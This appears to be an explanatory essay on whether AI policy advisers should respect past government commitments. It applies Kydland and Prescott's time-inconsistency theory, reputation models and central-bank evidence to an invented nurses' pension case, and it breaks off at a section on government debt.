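# Should AI policy advisers respect past commitments that look suboptimal now?

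## What an AI policy adviser is, and what counts as a past commitment

An AI policy adviser is an AI system that a government consults about which policy to choose. Governments inherit promises from their predecessors on pensions, taxes, debt and much else, so an AI adviser will eventually have to consider whether one should be kept. Some promises do most of their good before they fall due, because people believe them and plan around them. By the time the government has to keep such a promise, breaking it can look like an improvement.

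In an invented but ordinary case, a government in 1996 needs nurses for its public hospitals and cannot match private wages. It promises a pension of 20,000 a year to anyone who stays for thirty years, and 100,000 nurses do. In 2026, as they retire, the finance ministry asks an AI system whether to cut the pension to 18,000 and give the difference to poor families who live on 10,000. The hospitals now recruit on salary alone, so the ministry doesn't expect the cut to deter future staff.

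The system measures a household's welfare by the natural logarithm of its income, a common choice in economics because it makes an extra 1,000 count for more in a poor household than in a rich one. Each nurse loses 0.105 units of welfare (ln 20,000 − ln 18,000), and each family that receives 2,000 gains 0.182 units (ln 12,000 − ln 10,000). Measured welfare therefore rises by about 0.077 units per nurse, or about 7,700 units a year in total, so the system recommends the trim. It leaves the thirty years of nursing out of the calculation because no decision in 2026 can undo them.

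### The terms

The offer of 1996 is a commitment, meaning a public promise about future policy that a government makes so that others will act on it before it falls due. A minister who forecasts that pensions will probably rise has not made a commitment, because the minister did not intend anyone to rely on the forecast. A cabinet that decides something in private has not made one either. A commitment need not be legally binding. In most of the awkward cases, the government has the legal power to change its mind.

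Each nurse is a promisee, someone to whom the government made the commitment. Reliance is what promisees did, or gave up doing, because they expected the government to keep its commitment. Some nurses turned down jobs at private hospitals, and others saved less because they expected a pension. A nurse who would have stayed anyway is still a promisee, but with little or no reliance. Reliance is also hard to reverse, since a nurse of 60 cannot go back to age 32 and take the better-paid job.

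A welfare function is a rule that turns a description of how everybody fares into a single number, so that an adviser can rank policies. The logarithm above is part of one such rule, and a different rule might have favoured the nurses. Discounting means giving later years less weight than earlier ones. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in thirty years counts as about 41 today. Put together, the ministry's system maximises

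W = U(2026) + d·U(2027) + d²·U(2028) + …

where U is everybody's welfare in a given year and d is the discount factor, about 0.97 at a rate of 3 per cent. The sum has no last term. It does have a first one, and the years from 1996 to 2025 come before it.

An adviser built on this formula is a present-welfare adviser, meaning that it recommends whatever gives the most welfare from today onward, including all future years. It recommends the trim even when d is 1, which makes a year in the next century count as much as this one. It gives past promises no weight of their own, but if the trim led teachers or soldiers to stop believing in their own pensions, it would count the resulting harm, because that harm lies in the future.

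To re-optimise is to choose the best policy from today onward, treating everything already done as fixed. This is usually sensible. A government with a half-built dam should weigh the remaining cost of finishing it against the benefits, and ignore what it has already spent. The nurses differ from the dam because they were trying to predict this very decision when they chose where to work.

### Why an old commitment can look suboptimal

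An adviser that recalculates the best policy may judge an old commitment suboptimal for at least four reasons: people have already acted on it, new facts have arrived, values have changed, or the decision-maker is impatient. Real disputes tend to involve more than one of these reasons.

The promise to the nurses looks suboptimal now because people have already acted on it. Even if the government had foreseen everything in 1996, including how long the nurses would live and how many families would be poor, and had the same values and patience as now, it could still have been right to make the promise, because the hospitals needed staff. The trim would still raise measured welfare in 2026, because the hospitals have already had the nurses' thirty years of work. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan chosen at the start is no longer the best choice when its later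 steps fall due. This is the central puzzle, because it can arise even when nobody has made a mistake. The other reasons a commitment can look suboptimal complicate it.

New facts are the most familiar complication. Suppose the planners of 1996 expected nurses to draw the pension for eighteen years, but nurses now draw it for twenty-four. The promise costs a third more than expected, and part of the case for trimming it rests on this new information. A careful planner might have written an exception into the offer, such as a later pension age if lifespans rose, and the nurses might well have accepted it. They would hardly have accepted an exception that released the government from its promise once they had done the work.

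Values also change. A 1996 pension scheme might pay survivor benefits to a husband or wife but not to an unmarried partner. A later government, looking at the same facts, thinks this is unjust and wants to move the money. The welfare function itself has changed, and it is not obvious that the new one should govern a bargain people made under the old one.

Impatience is the easiest of these to mistake for the puzzle, because it can also overturn a plan without any new information or any change in view about what is good. A government might always give the current year twice the weight of any later year, perhaps because an election is near. In 1996, it would weigh 2026 and 2027 equally. In 2026, it would give 2026 double weight, and a trim that saves money immediately but does damage later would become attractive. An adviser with d close to 1 would advise against the trim whenever the later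 damage exceeded the saving. Patience makes no difference in the nurses' case, because there the trim is better in every future year.

One way to separate these explanations is to ask the question again with the facts, values and patience of 1996. If the trim still looks better, and the promise was not a mistake when it was made, the remaining explanation is that people have relied on the promise.

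### What governments ask of AI in late 2026

How far this applies to existing systems depends on what governments ask them to do. A system asked to summarise the pension scheme only has to report what the 1996 offer contained, but one asked to recommend whether to keep or reduce the pension needs a standard for judging which option is better.

Helming and Marsh's June 2026 guidelines for politicians and officials, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, call for closer supervision of a chatbot if its output could affect the goal, whose interests come first, the account of causes, the options considered or how an official justifies a recommendation. Copying figures from documents into a table doesn't require closer supervision. This test depends on what the output could affect rather than on job titles, so a summary can require closer supervision because of what it leaves out.

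In their worked example, an official asks a chatbot for the best approach to traffic congestion, and it proposes congestion pricing. When the official adds a concern for low-income commuters, the chatbot recommends more public transport instead. It had first treated "best" as "most efficient", though the official never chose that meaning. An AI adviser's value specification is the objective, constraints and instructions that determine what it recommends. The model's defaults fill in whatever part the user leaves blank, which is a large part when a ministry asks only whether it would be "best" to trim a pension.

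The tools the British government built for its officials mostly search and sort. *Building better government*, an official catalogue archived in July 2026, lists Consult, which groups answers to public consultations by theme (central government receives about 23 million such answers a year), and Lex, which searches legislation as far back as 1267. Scout, still in testing, checks major projects' papers for signs of risk. Redbox, a general chatbot for officials, reached more than 6,000 users before the government retired it in 2025, by which time departments had Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. It is unclear whether Parlex, a research assistant for parliamentary debates, is still running. The catalogue gives it over 700 active users, but Global Government Forum, in *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*, lists it among the pilots the science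 department has closed.

General-purpose models can do more than this. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, published in 2025 by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, described officials who used them to gather evidence and suggest a policy that would meet a given goal. The institute worried that a model's draft might implicitly rank one political principle above another, and that if the official didn't notice, the minister would receive the draft without seeing the trade-off. Keeping a promise to nurses and helping poor families are two such principles.

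British government guidance now covers how to prompt a model for a draft ministerial submission, the paper in which officials put a decision to a minister. The technology minister Ian Murray (2026) pointed to this guidance in *Ministers: Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer of 8 June. Officials must read the draft through for accuracy and relevance and verify its sources. Those checks should catch a wrong figure, but they could easily miss that a draft with correct figures doesn't weigh the promise of 1996.

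Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation that relies largely on unnamed officials, that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the June 2025 Spending Review. This could mean summarising the bids or ranking them, and only ranking would make the software an adviser in the full sense. Dunn also reports that text from a language model has gone into an act of parliament. The government describes a more modest use of AI in legislative drafting. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office: Artificial Intelligence*, it says that drafters use AI mostly to check and criticise drafts, and that a lead human drafter is responsible for the text.

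Ministers also consult chatbots themselves, though the evidence is patchy. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (April 2026), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, collects several cases. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts, asking them for two or three further ideas as he goes. When AlgorithmWatch made a freedom of information request for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had used no chatbots in his capacity as minister, though official and private use are hard to separate here.

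The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has described trying an AI tool on his government's "active pension" bill, which gives a tax break to people who work past retirement age. The results, down to particular wording, astonished him, but he did not name the tool. In a more modest British example, New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle had put to ChatGPT while technology secretary, including which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026), in *Home Office: Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament on 11 June that ministers, special advisers and officials may use only tools their department has approved. That rule does not cover whether a minister should ask an approved tool for a summary or a decision.

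The United Arab Emirates has gone further, at least on paper. In June 2025 the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and of the boards of all federal entities and government companies. It would analyse their decisions in real time and give technical advice. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes the board memberships as already in place.

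On 2 September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a more specific system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, it consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess each item before the cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and present recommendations. Later that month The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reported that Abu Dhabi's council had met for the first time with an "agentic" AI platform, meaning one that can carry out multi-step tasks by itself.

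The Cabinet AI Advisor's owners describe it as a recommending system. Their announcement gives no example of a recommendation that the cabinet accepted or rejected, so it is unclear how much ministers heed it. The announcement does give part of the value specification. The 32 advisers use an approved set of sources to assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal and relate it to national priorities. An impact assessment covers what would happen after the meeting, so an earlier cabinet's commitment would count only if the priorities or the approved sources happened to include it. In the speech that introduced the system, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, called the trust that the country had built over decades "the currency we rely on", but trust is not among the four listed impacts.

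## Why choosing the best action at each date defeats the best plan

Until 1977, economists had no strong argument against an adviser that considers only what will follow from today's decision. They did have other arguments for making governments follow rules. Henry Simons of the University of Chicago wrote in 1936 that a free-enterprise economy needs definite and stable rules about money. Milton Friedman later proposed that the central bank increase the money supply at a constant rate. He argued that the bank's actions take effect after long and variable delays, so its attempts to stabilize the economy can destabilize it, and that a rule would help the bank resist political pressure.

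These arguments rest on the weaknesses of officials. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, points out a gap in Friedman's case, which is that an official with discretion could always do whatever a good rule required and keep the option of doing something else. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, says that in the old debate nobody could see why an intelligent and well-meaning policymaker should restrict its own choices. By that reasoning, a capable and benevolent AI adviser would make rules unnecessary.

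Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found a reason to tie the hands of even a perfect policymaker.

### The term that drops out

Their government has an agreed measure of social welfare, S, which depends on its own policies and on what everybody else does. With only two periods, this is

S(x₁, x₂, p₁, p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the government's policies in each period, and x₁ and x₂ are the decisions of households and firms. Those decisions depend on policy:

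x₁ = X₁(p₁, p₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, p₁, p₂)

The expression for x₁ contains p₂, a policy the government has not yet carried out, because people act in the first period on what they expect in the second. For the nurses who worked thirty years for a pension, x₁ is the number who joined and stayed, and p₂ is the pension they receive in 2026.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if, at each date, it maximizes S given earlier decisions and given that the government will choose later policies in the same way. The name is misleading, because a government can arrive at a "consistent" policy by breaking every promise it has made. "Discretion", their word for choosing this way, is a clearer name for the resulting policy too.

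When the second period arrives, x₁ is history. A government with discretion adjusts p₂ until a small further change would do no good:

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) = 0

Here ∂S/∂p₂ is the change in S from a small increase in p₂ when nothing else moves. The product after it is the effect that works through people's decisions in the second period. A government that could fix p₂ at the start would solve a longer equation:

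∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) + (∂X₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on the earlier private decision, multiplied by the value of that decision. For the nurses, ∂X₁/∂p₂ is the number of additional nurses that a slightly larger pension would have kept in the public hospitals. The expression in square brackets is the value of each additional nurse, both directly and through what people later do differently because of her work. This term was a large part of the case for the pension in 1996, but the ministry's adviser rightly leaves it out in 2026 because the nurses' work is done.

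Re-optimising therefore gives the best plan only if the extra term was zero from the start, either because early decisions didn't respond to expected policy or because those decisions didn't affect welfare. A half-built dam meets this condition, since its concrete sets the same way whatever the government plans to do next. Kydland and Prescott, however, describe economic planning as "a game against rational economic agents" rather than a game against nature.

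The harm comes when nurses in 1996 can foresee what the adviser will do in 2026. The ministry raised only a cut to 18,000, but suppose the adviser could choose any figure, with one poor family for each nurse. It would move the amount t that maximizes ln(20,000 − t) + ln(10,000 + t), which is 5,000, leaving both households with 15,000. Because the promise doesn't enter this calculation, the adviser would split the same 30,000 evenly whether the 1996 offer had been 20,000 or 25,000.

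A nurse who worked this out in advance would have valued the offer at 15,000, and some of the 100,000 nurses would have gone to private hospitals. The government couldn't have won them back with a bigger promise, so it would have had to pay higher salaries at the time or run its wards with fewer staff.

### Flood plains, patents and savings

Kydland and Prescott illustrate the problem with a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that living there is worth 10 million to the residents, floods would do 30 million of damage to unprotected houses, and levees that prevent the damage cost 15 million. The net value is zero if the plain stays empty, minus 5 million if it is settled with levees, and minus 20 million if it is settled without them.

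If people believe the government will never build levees, they don't build houses on the flood plain. But once houses are there, spending 15 million on levees to prevent 30 million of damage is clearly right, and people can foresee this before they build. So unless a law forbids construction, people build the houses and the army's engineers then build the levees. The government makes the best choice available to it, but the result is worse than if the flood plain had stayed empty.

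Their other example is the patent. Once somebody has invented a new drug, the efficient policy is to let any firm copy it. A policymaker with no past commitments would, in Barro's account, cancel all old patents "once and for all" while continuing to issue new ones. But inventors would realize that their new patents would later be cancelled too. Hardly anyone proposes this. The usual question is how long a patent should last, since a longer one encourages invention but keeps prices high for longer. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to see that they were making a mistake in monetary policy that they would never make with patents.

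The same term is missing in both examples, but the people affected relied on opposite things. The inventor, like the nurses, relied on the government keeping its word and loses when it doesn't, whereas the families on the flood plain relied on the government breaking its word and gain when it does. The flood plain therefore illustrates the mechanism well but is a poor guide to what a government owes its pensioners.

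The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives a starker example. A government needs a fixed sum and can tax wages and the income from savings. People decide how much to save before it sets the tax rates, and how much to work afterwards. Once people have saved, the tax can no longer discourage them from saving, so a government that chooses the best rates at that point takes all the income from savings and taxes wages only for whatever it still needs. People foresee this and save nothing, so the tax on wages has to raise the whole sum. Both tax rates end up higher than under the best plan.

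Some people made a similar argument about American energy policy in 1977. They wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies, and argued that the tax couldn't affect decisions the companies had already made. Kydland and Prescott agreed, but they suspected that companies were already holding back from investing in new sources of oil because they expected such measures.

### Why a better optimiser does not help

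All of these examples can occur even when the government is sensible. Kydland and Prescott assume that everybody agrees on S, that S never changes, and that policymakers know the size and timing of the effects of their actions. They want to take discretion away from policymakers, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". Shortsightedness isn't the cause either, since a government with discretion considers how its decision affects the entire future.

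McCallum (2004), in *The 2004 Nobel Prize in Economics*, also argues that re-optimising fails "even when looking into the infinite future". Each new decision ignores how earlier expectations shaped present conditions. The economist Tesfatsion lists the causes one might suspect when a government abandons its plan, such as unforeseen shocks, changed preferences, miscalculated effects or a conflict between public and private aims. Four studies published between 1978 and 1980 gave examples in which a government abandons its plan even though none of these causes is present.

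Popular accounts can leave this out. *Time Consistency*, a primer on the economics blog Money and Banking, attributes the temptation to inflate to a policymaker "with a short horizon" and suggests longer horizons as part of the solution. A long horizon helps where a breach would damage trust the government needs later, but it does not restore the missing term.

Better information doesn't restore the term either. More data might improve the adviser's estimate of what an extra 2,000 does for a poor family, but the effect of a 2026 pension cut on nurses' decisions in 1996 would still be zero.

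Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that tries to steady the economy with an investment tax credit, which reduces the tax bill of firms that invest. Economists estimate how firms behave, and the government works out the best policy for that behavior. The firms then adapt to the new policy, which makes the estimate wrong, so the economists estimate again and the government chooses again.

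In one run, performance improved in the first two rounds but deteriorated after the third, and the process settled on a policy clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. The gap was equivalent to the economy's main variables being about 10 per cent off target on average. In another run, the process never settled, and the swings grew with every round. Whenever the process settled, the two economists could find a simple fixed rule that did better, usually by a wide margin.

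The model was small and its parameters were partly guesswork, so we can infer little about any real economy from the 10 per cent figure. But an AI adviser would follow nearly the same procedure if its developers retrained it on each year's data and it then recommended the best response to the behaviour in that data. Such an adviser could predict the next year well and still steer towards the wrong policy, because the behaviour in its data would partly be a response to its own earlier advice.

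### A worked example with inflation

The best-known application is to inflation. Suppose that unemployment is 5 per cent whenever people have predicted inflation correctly. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, so if prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. Writing i for inflation, e for the inflation people expected and u for unemployment, all in per cent,

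u = 5 − (i − e)

The central bank would like zero inflation and 3 per cent unemployment. It measures its loss as

L = i² + (u − 3)²

so that missing a target by two points is four times as bad as missing it by one.

The bank promises zero inflation, and people believe it. If it keeps the promise, unemployment stays at 5 and the loss is 0 + 2² = 4. If it re-optimises after people have set their wages, it chooses the inflation rate i that minimises i² + (2 − i)², which is i = 1. Unemployment then falls to 4 and the loss is 1 + 1 = 2, half the loss from keeping the promise.

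But people who understand how the bank chooses will not expect zero. If they expect 1, its best choice is 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, its best choice is 1.75. In general, if they expect a rate of e, its best choice is 1 + e/2, so their forecast is correct only when e is 2. With no surprise, unemployment is back at 5, and the loss is 2² + 2² = 8.

| Inflation people expect | What the bank does | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
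|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps its promise | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | Breaks a promise people believed | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Re-optimises, as people expected | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | Keeps a promise nobody believed | 0 | 7 | 16 |

Whichever of these rates people expect, the bank reduces its loss by re-optimising, from 4 to 2 or from 16 to 8. Yet a bank that people expect to re-optimise loses 8, twice as much as a bank that people trust to keep its promise. Once people expect inflation above about 0.83 per cent, even the bank's best choice leaves it with a loss of more than 4, so it would have done better with a trusted promise. Barro calls the kept promise the second-best outcome and discretion the third-best, and observes that pursuing the best outcome tends to push the economy into the third-best.

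A present-welfare adviser is in the same position as this bank. When the government asks for advice after people have formed their expectations, the adviser recommends inflation of 1 if they believed the promise and 2 if they didn't. Both answers are correct. But the adviser isn't biased against promises, because if the government asks earlier, when it can still bind its later choice, the adviser recommends a binding promise of zero. The timing of the question also explains why its advice on the nurses' pension changes between 1996 and 2026.

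### When the result holds

The argument fails if people's expectations don't respond to the way the government chooses. If nurses assume that future pensions will resemble past ones, the adviser can re-optimise without reducing the number who join. Kydland and Prescott accepted that economists still disagreed about how rational people's forecasts were, and they cited a study that had found systematic errors in firms' sales forecasts. They replied that the argument requires only that people have some idea of how policy will respond to events.

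AI advice could make policy easier to predict. A nurse deciding today whether to accept a job could ask the same commercial model the ministry's question. Her answer might differ from the ministry's, which may have used other instructions and data, but she would learn roughly how much promises count in the model's advice.

For the problem to arise, people must also rely on the plan before the government chooses. In the tax example, the savers, like the nurses, have already committed themselves when the government sets the rate. But people decide how much to work after they see the rate, so even a government that re-optimises takes account of the work the tax would discourage.

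Finally, the problem arises only if nothing binds the later choice. A contract that courts will enforce can remove the problem, but an ordinary law may not, since a legislature can repeal it. Barro gives the example of 1933, when the US Gold Standard Act failed to protect people who held gold or had contracts denominated in it. *Money and Banking* predicts that a statutory ban on bank bail-outs would fail for the same reason, because legislators facing a financial collapse would change the law.

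Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years, and that the rules be simple enough for anyone to notice a departure from them. A two-year delay would help someone who could sell a factory or change jobs in that time, but it would do little for a 60-year-old nurse who has relied on the existing policy for thirty years.

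A government may also keep its promises because it fears losing people's trust. Economists have since found ways to include past promises in the policy objective. The result does not favour every rule over discretion. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a rigid rule, such as a fixed exchange rate, can do worse if it prevents a central bank from responding to large shocks.

### Doubts about the inflation story

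The inflation example is the most famous application of the theory and probably the most disputed. It assumes that the central bank wants unemployment lower than the economy can sustain. Fischer calls the equivalent assumption in his own version crucial, and defends it by arguing that taxes discourage work and so keep employment too low even in normal times. If the bank aimed for 5 per cent unemployment instead of 3, it would have no reason to surprise anyone, and discretion would produce zero inflation.

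Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, thought real central bankers behave this way. He wrote afterwards that he had never been tempted to create surprise inflation and didn't believe his colleagues had either. In his view, a central bank can avoid the problem by aiming for the unemployment rate the economy can sustain.

Bennett McCallum objects that a central bank can recognise the temptation and resist it. The abstract of *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) rejects the assumption that a bank with no means of binding itself must act with discretion and produce too much inflation. A bank that resists can still respond to recessions, because how strongly it responds to the business cycle doesn't determine average inflation. Other economists reply that nobody would believe such a bank, since everyone can see it would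 gain by giving in. McCallum answers that people learn from what a bank does, and will come to expect it to keep following a rule if it follows the rule steadily.

In the worked example, a bank that switched to zero inflation while people still expected 2 per cent would push unemployment to 7 per cent and suffer a loss of 16. The loss would fall to 4 only after people had learned to expect zero inflation, so whether the switch was worthwhile would depend on how long that took.

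American experience gives McCallum some support. According to Money and Banking, inflation averaged 5.2 per cent a year from 1965 to 1989 and 2.0 per cent from 1990 to the late 2010s. The Federal Reserve announced no numerical target until 2012, so it seems to have changed its behaviour well before it made a formal promise. But oil prices also jumped in the 1970s, which would have raised inflation under almost any policy. And countries such as New Zealand and Sweden reformed their central banks with the time-inconsistency research in mind. So we can't tell from the inflation record how often central banks were caught in the trap.

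These doubts are weaker for an AI adviser that maximises present welfare than for a human central banker. McCallum's banker avoids the problem by declining to take the action that minimises L at that moment. An AI adviser that maximises W would not hold back in this way unless someone wrote that restraint into its value specification. Blinder's solution would be hard to copy for pensions, because his banker gives up only a target that the bank could never reach for long. A ministry that stopped wanting to help families on 10,000 a year would no longer be tempted to cut the nurses' pension, but it would also give up a goal it could achieve.

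## How far fear of lost trust keeps promises in place

A present-welfare adviser would still recommend keeping some promises, because it counts the future harm done when a breach makes people doubt the government's word. A far-sighted adviser might therefore recommend keeping most promises without giving the past any weight. Whether it would depends on how much trust a breach destroys and how soon the government needs that trust again.

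In the nurses' case, the trim raises measured welfare by about 7,700 units a year. Suppose the government also employs 500,000 teachers and soldiers who expect pensions. After the trim they might worry, save more than they would like or look for other jobs. If this harms each of them as much as losing more than about 1.5 per cent of their income would, the total loss exceeds the gain and the adviser recommends keeping the promise. If they take no notice, it recommends the trim.

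### One period of distrust

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out when the threat of lost trust is strong enough to make a government keep its promises. They compare the government's gain today from cheating (the "temptation") with its later loss from no longer being believed (the "enforcement"). In their model, people trust the announced inflation rate as long as they got the inflation they expected last time. After a breach, they expect the government to set whatever rate looks best to it at the time for one period, and then they trust it again.

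The central bank in the earlier inflation example has a loss of 4 if it keeps a promise people believe, 2 if it breaks it, and 8 if people expect it to re-optimise. Cheating therefore gains it 2 this year and costs it 4 next year. If next year counts for d times as much as this year, the bank keeps its promise when

4d ≥ 2

so d must be at least one half. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the promise is safe. The distrust would have to arrive more than 23 years after the breach to count for too little.

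If d is below one half, the bank can't credibly promise zero inflation, but it can credibly promise a higher rate. When people believe an announced rate of r, the bank gains (2 − r)²/2 by cheating and loses 4 − r² from a year of distrust. With d at 0.3, the lowest rate it can credibly announce is 0.5 per cent. Barro and Gordon call the lowest credible rate the best enforceable rule. A government that cares less about next year has to announce a higher rate, and they expect this to happen in wartime.

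The threshold of one half comes from the numbers in this example. In Barro and Gordon's version, the gain from cheating equals the undiscounted loss from a period of distrust, so any discounting makes the ideal promise unbelievable. They point out that a different cost function could change this.

The threshold also depends on how long people stay distrustful. If they never believed the bank again, cheating would leave it worse off by 4 in every later year, and the promise would hold with d as low as one third. *Sustainable Plans* (Chari and Kehoe, 1990) studies this harsher threat in a repeated version of the savings-tax problem. Once people expect the government to take all their savings, they save nothing. The government then loses nothing by setting the tax on savings at 100 per cent, which confirms their distrust.

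Chari and Kehoe prove that no lasting outcome is worse than permanent distrust, so the threat of it is the strongest available. A tax plan can survive only if, at every date, continuing with it is worth at least as much as the best possible breach at that date followed by permanent distrust. In their numerical example, the best plan can survive once the next period counts for about a tenth as much as the present one. But permanent distrust can also last however patient the government is, so patience makes trust possible without guaranteeing it.

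### What the threat depends on

Fear of lost trust can keep a promise in place only if the public can see a breach. Inflation depends partly on events that a central bank doesn't control, so people can't always tell cheating from bad luck. Barro and Gordon suggest that people would then withdraw their trust whenever inflation passed some critical level, so they would sometimes punish a bank that had kept its word.

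*"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey 2003) examines a central bank that can either fix the path of its exchange rate, which everyone can observe, or aim for a rate of money growth, which people can only infer from inflation. The bank may do better with the exchange-rate policy, even though inflation may fluctuate more under it, because people never lose trust in the bank when it has kept its promise. Pension cuts also differ in how easy they are to see. A nurse would notice a cut from 20,000 to 18,000 in her first payment, but she might take years to notice a less generous adjustment for rising prices.

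The government must also expect to need trust again. If everybody knows the last date on which it will need trust, it will cheat on that date whatever happened before. Good behaviour on the previous date therefore gains it nothing, so it cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date, so the distrustful outcome is the only one possible in Chari and Kehoe's model. If the need for trust might end but no last date is certain, the damage is smaller, and the effect is like that of a lower d. The ministry in the nurses' case is close to this last date because its hospitals no longer use pensions to recruit.

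Fear of lost trust may also weaken as ministers near the end of their time in office. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, discusses models in which the public can't tell whether a policymaker is truly committed to low inflation. An uncommitted policymaker imitates a committed one for most of the term, then starts to inflate towards the end. Rogoff doubts that the end of a term is so decisive, because a policymaker who cares about social welfare should realise that a late breach would make people suspicious of their successor. Governments also seem to distort policy most when they are standing for re-election, not in their final term.

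Finally, people have to lose trust together, because no single worker can punish a central bank. Each worker is only trying to forecast inflation correctly, and it makes sense to expect 2 per cent only if other people expect it too. The model does not determine how long the distrust lasts or whether it begins at all. Rogoff concludes that these models replace a cooperation problem with a coordination problem. He is "extremely uncomfortable" with the suggestion that a government could solve the coordination problem by announcing the outcome it wants, because governments have obvious reasons to make false announcements.

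Rogoff thinks the least plausible assumption may be that people react as strongly to a tiny breach as to an enormous one. If they react less to small breaches, a government that would not dare break a promise outright might still weaken it a little at a time.

### Penalties and independent central bankers

Penalties other than lost trust can also deter a breach. *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games* (Barthélemy and Mengus, 2024) adds a fixed penalty for departing from an announced policy, which might stand for embarrassment, the trouble of changing a law, or a court that demands reasons. In the inflation example, a penalty of 0.5 would be enough to lower inflation from 2 per cent to 1, and a penalty of 2 would bring it to zero.

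The most surprising result is that a tiny penalty for breaking a promise can be enough to undo self-fulfilling expectations. Suppose banks take large risks because each expects the others to do the same and expects the government to rescue them all. The government announces that its rescue would be slightly smaller than the one it would prefer when the time came. Each bank now finds its own risk a little too large for that rescue, so it cuts back, and the expectation of a general rescue collapses. The announced rescue is so close to the government's preferred one that even a tiny penalty makes the announcement believable.

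A tiny penalty for breaking promises works in many one-off situations, but it selects only the best outcome that the government would actually carry out. A promise that the government would gain a lot by breaking still needs a large penalty. Barthélemy and Mengus add that a tiny penalty is generally not enough when people face yes-or-no choices, such as whether to take a nursing job, and may not be enough when the government sees their behaviour imperfectly or the situation repeats.

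Another approach is to give the decision to someone with different aims. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposes a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. If the banker in the inflation example gave inflation four times its usual weight, people would expect inflation of 0.5 per cent and get it. Society's loss, still measured with the usual weight, would fall from 8 to 4.25. But such a banker does too little for employment after a large shock, so Rogoff recommends a weight on inflation that is large but finite.

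*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* instead proposes keeping society's weights and lowering the inflation target. A bank that would otherwise produce 2 per cent inflation when society wants zero should aim for minus 2. It then produces zero and still responds fully to shocks, at least if unemployment doesn't persist from one period to the next. Oddly, the bank misses its official target every year. In both proposals, an official whose objective differs from society's achieves more of what society wants than one who shares it exactly.

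A government that can appoint such an official can usually replace them too, so these arrangements depend on its willingness to leave them alone.

### Evidence from central banks

Legislatures have mostly strengthened the legal independence of central banks. *Central bank independence* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) cites a count in which reforms after 2016 raised independence in 35 cases and lowered it in 7, though another researcher finds many reversals over the past two decades.

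The benefits of central bank independence seem to arrive slowly. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) find in *Long run inflation* that greater independence reduces inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. Romelli (2025), in slides also titled *Long run inflation*, notes that earlier studies found the short-run link mainly in advanced economies. A European Central Bank study covered in Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) estimates that a reform of average size raised credibility by 6 per cent after ten years. The study measures credibility by how closely inflation matched the official target, which is not quite the same as whether people believed the target. The ECB also has an interest in the result because it is itself an independent central bank.

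Comparisons between countries have a more basic weakness, since a country that dislikes inflation may both protect its central bank and keep inflation low for other reasons. Ministers also don't always follow the law. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, therefore studied what happened when governments changed the central bank governor. They collected 132 changes in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024 and judged 50 of them to be politically motivated. The share was 48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent in advanced economies, and was almost unrelated to the central bank's legal independence.

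After a government announced a political change, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster. This is roughly what the inflation example predicts when a central bank breaks a promise people believed, which suggests that the temptation to break such promises is real. But Romelli's slides cite studies in which political pressure on the US Federal Reserve raised prices and did little for the real economy.

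The damage to trust depended on the new governor's views. Forecasters raised their long-term inflation expectations by 0.5 to 1 percentage points within two years if the new governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government. Those expectations didn't change after the political appointment of an orthodox governor. So people seem to react to how serious a breach looks, as Rogoff suspected, and a government that interferes discreetly may lose little lasting trust.

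Bolhuis and colleagues had to infer motives from news reports, and most of the political changes took place in a small number of countries. A government may also replace its governor because it expects economic trouble. The researchers adjust for earlier trends, but they can't observe everything the government knew.

### Evidence from government debt

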